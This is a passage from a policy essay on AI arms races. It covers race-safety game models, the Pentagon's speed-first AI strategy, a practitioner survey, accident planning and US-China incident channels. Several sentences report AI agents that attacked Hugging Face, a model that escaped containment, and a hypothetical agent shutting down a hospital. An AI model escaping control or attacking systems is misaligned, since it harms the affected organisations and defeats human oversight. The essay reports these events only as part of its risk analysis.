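This simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. So the leader can stay ahead with a safety level as high as *D*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. If it is any more careful, the follower will drop its own precautions and win. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

| Leader's advantage (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
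| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

The leader wins the race in all three cases, and may still cause a disaster that harms everyone, including itself.

This model contains one of the better arguments for superiority. A wide lead lets a state be more careful, and once *D* is as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe and still win. But a state that is only slightly ahead has to be nearly as reckless as its rival would be to keep its lead.

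How a state gets its lead also matters. Suppose it doubles its lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but alarms its rival in the process, as the security dilemma would predict, and enmity rises from 0.4 to 1. The level of safety it can maintain then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so disaster becomes more likely despite the larger lead.

The percentages mean little, because nobody can measure a real lead or real enmity on the model's scales. Some of the model's results are also too extreme to believe. If two teams are exactly equal, it predicts certain disaster however mild their rivalry, because even the smallest advantage decides the race. The model also assumes that safety work can only hurt a team's chances of winning. But a missile that hits friendly aircraft is a worse weapon as well as a more dangerous one, so some safety testing helps a state compete.

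### Do more rivals and better information make the race worse?

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when the teams' abilities are random, spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more ability matters compared with cutting corners. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
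|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's ability is known, the danger rises because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in ability than the teams in a two-team race. The exception is when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. Later researchers also conclude that more competitors mean less safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed.

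Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's ability. A leader that learns its rival is close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead. It has less reason to drop them if it doesn't know the rival is close, so on this view good spying could make a race more dangerous.

This result does not hold in every case. When enmity is low, a race in which everyone's ability is public can be safer than one in which each team knows only its own. The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. If a small lead gave only a slightly better chance of winning, two close rivals would gain less from cutting corners, and two states that discovered they were far apart in ability might both take fewer risks.

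### Can safer technology increase the risk?

In a draft they mark as preliminary, Stafford and colleagues model two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. The first to succeed gains a lasting strategic advantage, but a disaster would hurt both states more than losing would.

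If engineers make the most powerful version of a military technology safer, states that had avoided it because it was too dangerous may decide to use it. This is called risk compensation. Another example is a driver who gets better brakes and then drives faster.

In one example, one state is ahead, enmity is fairly low (0.3), and the cautious version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If the most powerful version's risk is above about 20 percent, both states wait, then use the cautious version if the follower catches up. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the follower still waits. Below about 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage.

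In this example, the race as a whole has about a 4 percent chance of ending in disaster when the most powerful version's risk is 21 percent. If engineers cut that risk to 15 percent, the overall chance of disaster rises to about 16 percent. Even if they cut it almost to 5 percent, the overall chance would be slightly above 5 percent. The overall chance rises because the states respond to the improvement in safety by moving faster, which adds more risk than the engineers removed.

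Making the most powerful version of a technology safer is more likely to reduce the overall risk when rivals are bitter, because they are already willing to use it when it is very dangerous. Reducing enmity never increases the risk in this model, whatever the technology.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also complicates the argument that a wide lead makes a race safer. In its model, the follower can also cause a disaster, whereas only the winner can in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to give it a real chance, it may risk deploying something it barely understands. It would become more careful if it caught up, because it could compete without taking such a large risk.

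The leader may also rush, to end the race before the follower has an accident. A lead is therefore safest when it is large enough to make the follower give up. Few American officials expect a lead over China that large.

### When would both sides slow down?

Newer models differ on whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes two countries that each choose between racing to superintelligence and observing a moratorium. A country that wins while observing a moratorium faces no risk of catastrophe, while one that wins by racing avoids catastrophe 85 percent of the time. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage.

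Suppose the countries are evenly matched, a catastrophe is worth 0, and racing against a country that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. Each country's expected payoffs are then:

| | *W* = 0.3 | *W* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| It races, its rival pauses | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both race | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| It pauses, its rival races | 0.68 | 0.47 |

When the winner's advantage is 0.3, the game is a stag hunt, so the countries can avoid a race if they trust each other. When the advantage is 0.6, it is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. With these numbers, the game changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma at 0.4.

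How much risk a government accepts depends heavily on how decisive it thinks a lead would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. An investor who faces an irreversible gamble usually does better to wait, especially if a mistake would be costly. A state that waits avoids making the mistake itself, but its rival can still make it. The paper argues that fear of coming second will therefore outweigh even the prospect of a catastrophe, and that states will dismantle their safeguards if they see coming second as an infinite loss. The second claim is true almost by definition, since no finite risk can outweigh an infinite loss, but it is less clear that governments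 see coming second this way.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a similar problem. It concludes that racing countries will cut their work on alignment, meaning efforts to make AI do what its owners intend, to the bare minimum. Its formula defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. This leaves out accidents, so a country that maximizes security by this definition has no reason to spend anything on preventing them.

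*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) responds to a proposal that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made in September 2026 to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. It presents a model in which two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one version, both firms may keep racing even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI possibly can.

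*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also reports that, in this model, a low risk of disaster lets the race continue forever, but a high enough risk rules it out. It adds that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

This last result differs from the finding that ignorance is safest because that finding comes from a race that happens only once. In such a race, a leader can use information about its rival only to decide how many precautions to drop. Firms that choose their speed repeatedly can each slow down on condition that the other does too, which requires seeing what the other is doing.

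### The Pentagon's case for speed

The models assume that states will trade safety for speed, and the Pentagon has endorsed that trade for military AI. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued a strategy on January 9 in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that therefore "speed wins". He told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

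Hegseth ordered that the latest AI models be ready for use within 30 days of public release, and that this be a primary criterion when buying models. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not set by law. His list of "blockers" to eliminate includes obstacles in testing and certification as well as in contracting and hiring, and he wanted officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

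The strategy covers military operations as well as office software. One of its seven leading projects is to develop AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues report in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 also directed the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt new models faster.

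There are good reasons for some of this. Hegseth argued that AI models are getting smarter and more robust so quickly that the military can't rely on ones that are months or years old. Suppose an old model makes mistakes in 4 percent of tasks and a new one in 2 percent. Keeping the old one for six months while testing the new one would lead to twice as many mistakes in that time as switching immediately. He also wanted troops to try systems early and send comments within days. This resembles the constant contact with users that, according to Jeffrey Ding, made the Air Force's software work so well during the evacuation of Kabul.

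But an average error rate can hide a rare and serious failure. Suppose testers run 1,000 realistic trials in the 30 days and see no serious errors. They can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 0.3 percent. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting program, claims to have sped up targeting to 5,000 targets in a single day. At that pace, an error rate of 0.3 percent would mean 15 serious errors a day. Automated tests can run far more than 1,000 trials, but making them resemble a battle against an enemy who is trying to confuse the system is hard.

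The strategy is weakest where it ranks the risk of delay above the risk of using a flawed model for every use of AI. Waiting months for a better model to summarize meetings would be foolish because a clumsy summary does little harm, but that reasoning doesn't apply to choosing targets. Hegseth doesn't estimate the risk of delay or the risk of using a flawed model.

A few days after releasing the strategy, Hegseth spoke at a SpaceX site in Texas and praised Elon Musk's advice to question every requirement, delete the dumb ones and "accelerate like hell", according to the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*. SpaceX has learned a great deal by blowing up uncrewed test rockets. That method works when failures are contained, but a military AI failure during a crisis might not be contained.

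### Is the belief in a race itself the danger?

Scharre had warned against this way of thinking seven years earlier in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019). He argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems, not that it would fall behind in AI.

The model of Armstrong and colleagues helps explain how a mistaken belief could make disaster more likely. If the leader is ahead by 0.6 and enmity is 1, but the leader thinks its advantage is only 0.2, it will choose a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.6. Its mistake about the rival doubles the chance of disaster from 40 to 80 percent.

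A false belief that a rival is racing can also lead the rival to race. Hegseth's strategy is public and refers to "the AI arms race", so Chinese officials can read that the United States intends to put speed first. If they respond by hurrying, his description will become more accurate.

However, Scharre's warning is strongest as an argument against exaggerating the race, and it gives a government no guidance if its rival really is close behind. By 2026 he thought the United States had no discernible advantage in AI. If so, the competition is real as well as perceived, and a state that ignores it could lose to a less careful rival.

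In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* (*Inkstick*), Abou-Elias and Hartung criticize the new strategy more sharply, objecting that it measures success by how quickly the military adopts technology rather than how well the technology works. They recall that officials and contractors claimed in the 1991 Gulf War that laser-guided weapons needed only one bomb per target. Government auditors later found that each destroyed target had taken an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided ones.

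Their objection is partly unfair, since Hegseth also ordered officials to measure how AI affects the military's missions. But he told them to focus their monthly reports on the speed of deployment, and people tend to work toward the numbers their superiors check most often.

War on the Rocks is more sympathetic. It describes the barriers the Pentagon has removed as "long overdue for removal". Its main complaint is that the Pentagon hasn't built up the ability to evaluate what it deploys. It argues that rushed evaluation can even slow adoption, because operators will stop using a system if nobody can tell them when it fails.

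The Pentagon's efforts to adopt AI quickly have had mixed results so far. Daily users of GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI, rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. The Navy's own strategy has since also treated slow adoption as a bigger risk, and it calls for running language models on warships even when the ships are cut off from outside communications. But the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its leading projects, War on the Rocks reports.

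Oversight has not grown at the same pace. In *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, Oliverio (2026) reports government auditors' finding that the office that has overseen the Pentagon's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. Three people can't examine much of what a department with three million personnel is doing, though more staff would not guarantee safer systems.

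### What do national security practitioners think?

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues of 111 national security practitioners. Most had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents were closely divided over speed and safety. Thirty-eight percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned toward safety, and 29 percent leaned toward speed, so the last two groups differed by only a few people. More respondents strongly favored safety (12 percent) than speed (2 percent).

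Many respondents thought the government was too slow. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent chose the speed of response, the most common answer. Slow procurement came up in about a quarter of the answers about what held back military AI. One respondent complained of "a culture that confuses caution with control".

Yet the military risk that worried respondents most was AI speeding up operations beyond what human commanders can control, which 62 percent put among their top three. These views are compatible, because an armed force can buy software faster without letting the software make decisions faster. Respondents also wanted more testing, which they rated the most effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe.

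The survey also asked how likely an AI catastrophe is to kill more than ten million people by 2050, and how much risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both. Of these, 45 percent put the risk above the level they thought society should accept, and another 16 percent put both in the same range.

The sample is not representative. The researchers recruited people through their professional networks, which probably brought in more people who worry about AI. Their funder, the Future of Life Institute, has published a call for a ban on superintelligence. But the same people might be more worried now, because the survey closed on July 15, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents.

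### What do outsiders know about China?

The case for speed depends partly on what China is doing, but outsiders know very little about how the Chinese military tests its AI or how much risk it accepts. They know more about what capabilities it wants and how good Chinese models are. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a review of Chinese military procurement documents that found sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites. They also cite the Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at about 3 points in 2026, down from 17 in 2023.

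China may also be gaining experience from the war in Ukraine. In July 2026 *The Insider*, *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde* reported that Russia had traded combat data from the war for Chinese AI capacity. Hegseth's strategy lists two decades of American combat data among the advantages that no other military can replicate, but if the report is right, China has found a partial substitute.

Chinese companies seem to have some of the same trouble controlling their models as American ones. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a *Wired* report that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot had also escaped containment. The report concerns a civilian developer, so it doesn't show whether Chinese military officers would rush such a model into use.

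If the Chinese military tests its systems slowly, the United States has more time for its own tests than Hegseth assumes. If China fields them as soon as they are ready, the United States is under real pressure, but there is also a real risk of a Chinese accident. The public part of Hegseth's strategy doesn't name China or estimate how quickly any rival is putting AI into use.

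## Can a state reduce accident risk without giving up its lead?

Danzig wants the United States to keep seeking superiority and to get better at handling the accidents he expects to come with it. In the summary of his report that CNAS published, he recommends planning for accidents as seriously as for attacks, designing systems that do less harm when they fail, and helping opponents keep control of their own systems. The United States can do the first two by itself, but the third is harder because China and Russia have to want the help.

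Armed forces put a lot of effort into rehearsing for enemy attacks, and Danzig would have them spend some of it rehearsing for accidents. An exercise might begin with a call from Beijing claiming that an American AI agent has shut down a Chinese hospital. The players would have to find out whether this was true, stop the agent, and decide how much secret evidence to show China to prove that nobody had ordered the shutdown. Such exercises would take up officers' time but would not reduce the United States' lead. They could also save time in a real crisis. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents were probably behind the attack on Hugging Face.

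Good design can limit the harm before anyone has to respond. Breaking Defense reports that Danzig favors built-in off switches like the one in Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's centrifuges. Stuxnet's designers set it to stop spreading in June 2012, but long before then it had escaped from its target and reached roughly 100,000 computers. It did little damage to them because it attacked only machines that controlled a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. This restriction limited the harm more than the off switch did.

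Off switches are also hard to design for combat. If a drone lands whenever it loses contact with its operator, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it carries on, jamming won't stop it, but its owner can't stop it either. Nuclear weapons designers call a similar problem "always/never": a bomb must always work when the president orders it to and never work otherwise. A partial solution is to let different functions fail in different ways. A drone that loses contact could keep flying and looking for targets but lose the ability to fire after 20 minutes.

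### Six questions to ask before starting a program

A weapon is easier to change before it is built. Danzig's report includes six questions that Jason Matheny, then the director of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, wanted answered before the agency began a new program. The table applies them to a swarm of autonomous attack drones. The answers are guesses, but they show how the questions work. A "red team" is a group that plays the enemy or looks for flaws.

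| IARPA's question | A possible answer for the drone swarm |
|---|---|
| How long would a major competitor need to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? How long would a terrorist group with al-Qaeda's resources in the 2000s need? | China might need only months, since it dominates the market for small drones. Terrorists might need years to copy the software that coordinates the swarm, but could use simpler drones much sooner. |
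| Would we regret developing it if someone leaked, stole or copied it? Would any advantage from being first last? | Quite possibly, because American bases and ships would be good targets. An advantage in training might last, but one in the drones themselves probably wouldn't. |
| How could foreign intelligence misinterpret the program, and how can we reduce that risk? | A swarm that can hunt for mobile missile launchers looks like preparation for a nuclear first strike. Officials could announce tests in advance and hold them far from a rival's nuclear forces. |
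| Can we develop defenses before the offensive system, or alongside it? | Yes. The same engineers could test jammers and cheap interceptors against the swarm. |
| Can we make it harder to steal, copy or mass-produce? | Only partly. The software could erase itself after a crash, but anyone can buy motors and cameras. |
| Which red-team exercises would help, and whose opinion would we respect? | Give engineers a crashed drone and three months to copy it. Ask Ukrainian soldiers how they would defeat the swarm. |

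The question about regret is hard to answer because it depends on what others would have built anyway. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute thinks individuals and criminal groups can already easily buy or make autonomous weapons, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). If she is right, canceling the swarm would do little to keep such weapons from terrorists, but building defenses first would still help.

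The six questions cover theft, copying and misunderstanding, but none directly concerns a malfunction. A program could do well on all six and still produce a system that attacks the wrong people. An agency worried about accidents should also ask what the system will do when it is wrong and who could stop it.

For a swarm, the answer depends on whether the drones make mistakes independently. If each of 1,000 drones has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking the wrong target on a flight, and their mistakes are independent, at least one will do so on about 10 percent of flights. If the mistakes instead come from one shared software flaw, all 1,000 drones will attack the wrong targets on about 1 flight in 10,000, and none will on the rest. The average number of mistakes is the same, but testers are much less likely to find the shared flaw, and its consequences are much worse.

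### Can safety be an advantage in itself?

Danzig treats accidents as a side effect of superiority, while Jackson, in his July 2026 paper for RAND, argues that managing accidents well could help a country win the competition over AI. He describes this competition as a pentathlon, in which countries race to develop advanced AI, adopt it in their economies, use it for military power, dominate the world market and avoid a large-scale disaster. In his account, developing advanced AI first wins only the short race. Over the longer one, countries accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from the accidents it causes. Jackson finds that neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's latest five-year plan treats the ability to manage AI risk as a source of national advantage.

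In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up in the sprint loses 5 percent less to accidents than the winner, which is enough for it to win the marathon. His graph has no amounts, so these are invented. Advanced AI is worth 100 a year to each country, the winner loses 90 a year to accidents, and the runner-up starts three years later and loses 85.5 a year. The winner is 30 ahead when the runner-up starts, but the runner-up gains 4.5 on it every year and catches up in just under seven years. If the winner loses only 20 a year to accidents and the runner-up still loses 5 percent less, the runner-up gains only 1 a year and needs 240 years to catch up.

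So a small advantage in safety matters a lot only if accidents cancel out most of AI's benefits, and Jackson accepts that the damage from accidents has been relatively modest so far. His argument also fits economies better than wars, because a country can spend a decade catching up economically but doesn't have that time during an invasion.

Still, a military can lose its advantage during a war if its weapons are unsafe. In the middle of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army took its Patriot batteries off automatic mode because it couldn't trust the system, and so gave up some of their speed.

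### What have rivals done together before?

Danzig takes the Cold War as his model for working with opponents. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on several measures to reduce the risk of accidents while still competing for better weapons.

The United States developed coded locks for its nuclear weapons after members of Congress visited NATO bases in 1960 and found armed German fighter planes guarded by a lone American soldier with a rifle. The locks, called permissive action links, prevent a weapon from being armed without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in 1962. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech, partly hoping the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. It later did, but nobody has shown that the speech was the reason.

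The United States was less willing to share the locks with Pakistan. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons but had decided against giving it the locks. Some officials thought sharing them would violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars the recognized nuclear powers from helping others to acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials worried that American locks would contain a secret way to disable their weapons. Pakistan said it had developed its own codes.

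The hotline of 1963 required much less trust. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous year, American officials had needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The two governments agreed to install and staff teleprinters at both ends of a direct link. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israel attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and US Navy planes took off to help it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier where the planes were going and why. The Soviet Union might not have overreacted without the message, but sending it involved almost no sacrifice.

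A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with nuclear accidents more directly. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental and unauthorized use, and to give notice before testing missiles that would fly beyond its territory toward the other. Each also promised to notify the other immediately of an unexplained nuclear incident or a suspicious signal on its warning systems if this could create a risk of nuclear war. But each government judged for itself whether that risk existed. After NORAD's false alarm in November 1979 reached the newspapers, Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain. The Soviet Union kept its own false alarm of 1983 secret, and the public learned what Stanislav Petrov had done only in the 1990s. Both governments seem to have found it hard to report the kind of mistake the agreement was meant to cover.

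The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea has the best record. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and banned them from aiming guns or missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints in private.

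American officials counted more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the drop, but relations were terrible again by 1983. The agreement did not settle where ships were allowed to sail. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

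None of these measures required the United States to give up a weapon or slow its research, which made them easier to accept but also limited what they could achieve. Danzig told Breaking Defense that arms control made the world safer on balance, and he notes that there are nine nuclear powers today instead of the dozens that many experts expected in the 1960s. American alliances and the cost of nuclear weapons probably also helped keep that number low.

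### Why might a state refuse to help its rival?

Safety technology can make a rival stronger. A government that trusts the locks on its nuclear weapons can send them to more places and keep them readier to use. Pakistan was believed to store its warheads in pieces, and some Americans feared that locks would encourage it to keep them assembled. Stafford and colleagues found this effect, called risk compensation, in their model. If locks cut the danger from each assembled weapon by 90 percent, the total danger would fall by half if Pakistan assembled five times as many weapons, but double if it assembled 20 times as many.

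A state can reduce this problem by sharing general principles instead of designs, as McNaughton did. It can also help with measures that add little to a rival's strength, such as investigating accidents or testing warning systems for false alarms. But some safety work also makes weapons more effective. For example, a method that stops a swarm from attacking the wrong target improves its accuracy in combat.

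Another difficulty is that software is hard to check. An inspector could see that a drone does not fire without an order, and its owner could install different software the next day. The incidents-at-sea agreement avoided this problem because it governed behavior that other people could see. An American captain could see a Soviet ship's guns pointing at him without inspecting the ship. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft. Rules about how close such craft may come to each other would be easy to check, unlike a ban on certain software.

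States may also use safety talks to compete. The historian John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that governments have sought arms control to reduce weapons, to stabilize the balance between rivals and to gain an advantage. In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), he argues that Nixon and Kissinger sought an advantage in the SALT talks. Brendan Rittenhouse Green makes a similar argument.

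Competitive motives played some part even in the incidents-at-sea talks. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, and the Americans refused, partly because these would have made it harder to watch the Soviet fleet. The two sides signed anyway, because neither wanted to lose a ship in a collision. Competitive motives therefore don't rule out an agreement, but they give each side reason to be suspicious. If the United States offered to exchange methods for testing AI models, Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether the Americans were trying to find out how good China's models were.

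### Where do agreements stand now?

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, expired in February 2026, and no treaty now limits either arsenal. On November 19, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the statement also gave no timetable and that Putin said nobody would have to comply.

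China has little reason to accept limits now. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has somewhat more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have over 5,000. China has long insisted that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates. Xi left this condition out of his statement in Shenzhen, though he may not have meant anything by it. He also proposed a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

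Earlier talks broke down over unrelated disputes. The United States ended its strategic dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and China declined to follow up on a November 2023 nuclear meeting because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

Declarations on military AI have lost support from the countries that matter most. The United States and China both backed a modest call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024. In Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the next document, and the United States and China did not. The United States issued its own declaration in 2023, which calls on states to test their systems and be able to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and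 Russia have not.

Talks in Geneva on binding rules for autonomous weapons have also stalled. In November 2026 nearly 100 countries wanted to adopt such rules quickly, but the talks require consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Mother Jones reports that the participants gave themselves two more years to produce proposals, which may not be binding.

The most promising new arrangement is between the United States and China. On September 25, 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced regular talks on AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a nearly identical statement from the Chinese government. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent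 said on November 10 that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, they went somewhat further, at least by the American account. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved when the military uses AI to make decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different commitments. An officer who approves whatever the computer recommends might satisfy either, and Danzig expects little benefit from that kind of approval. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or of when the two governments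 would negotiate them.

Bessent wants AI companies to keep the American lead, and he saw no conflict between that and the agreement. The incident channel fits this view because reporting an accident doesn't slow anyone's research. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

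The two governments also have to decide what to report. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce more alerts and more embarrassment, which governments will probably try to avoid, judging by the 1971 agreement. With a high threshold, the first alert might come in the middle of a crisis.

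Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for the United States and China to develop a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. China has often been unwilling to talk during crises. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China refused the US Defense Secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.
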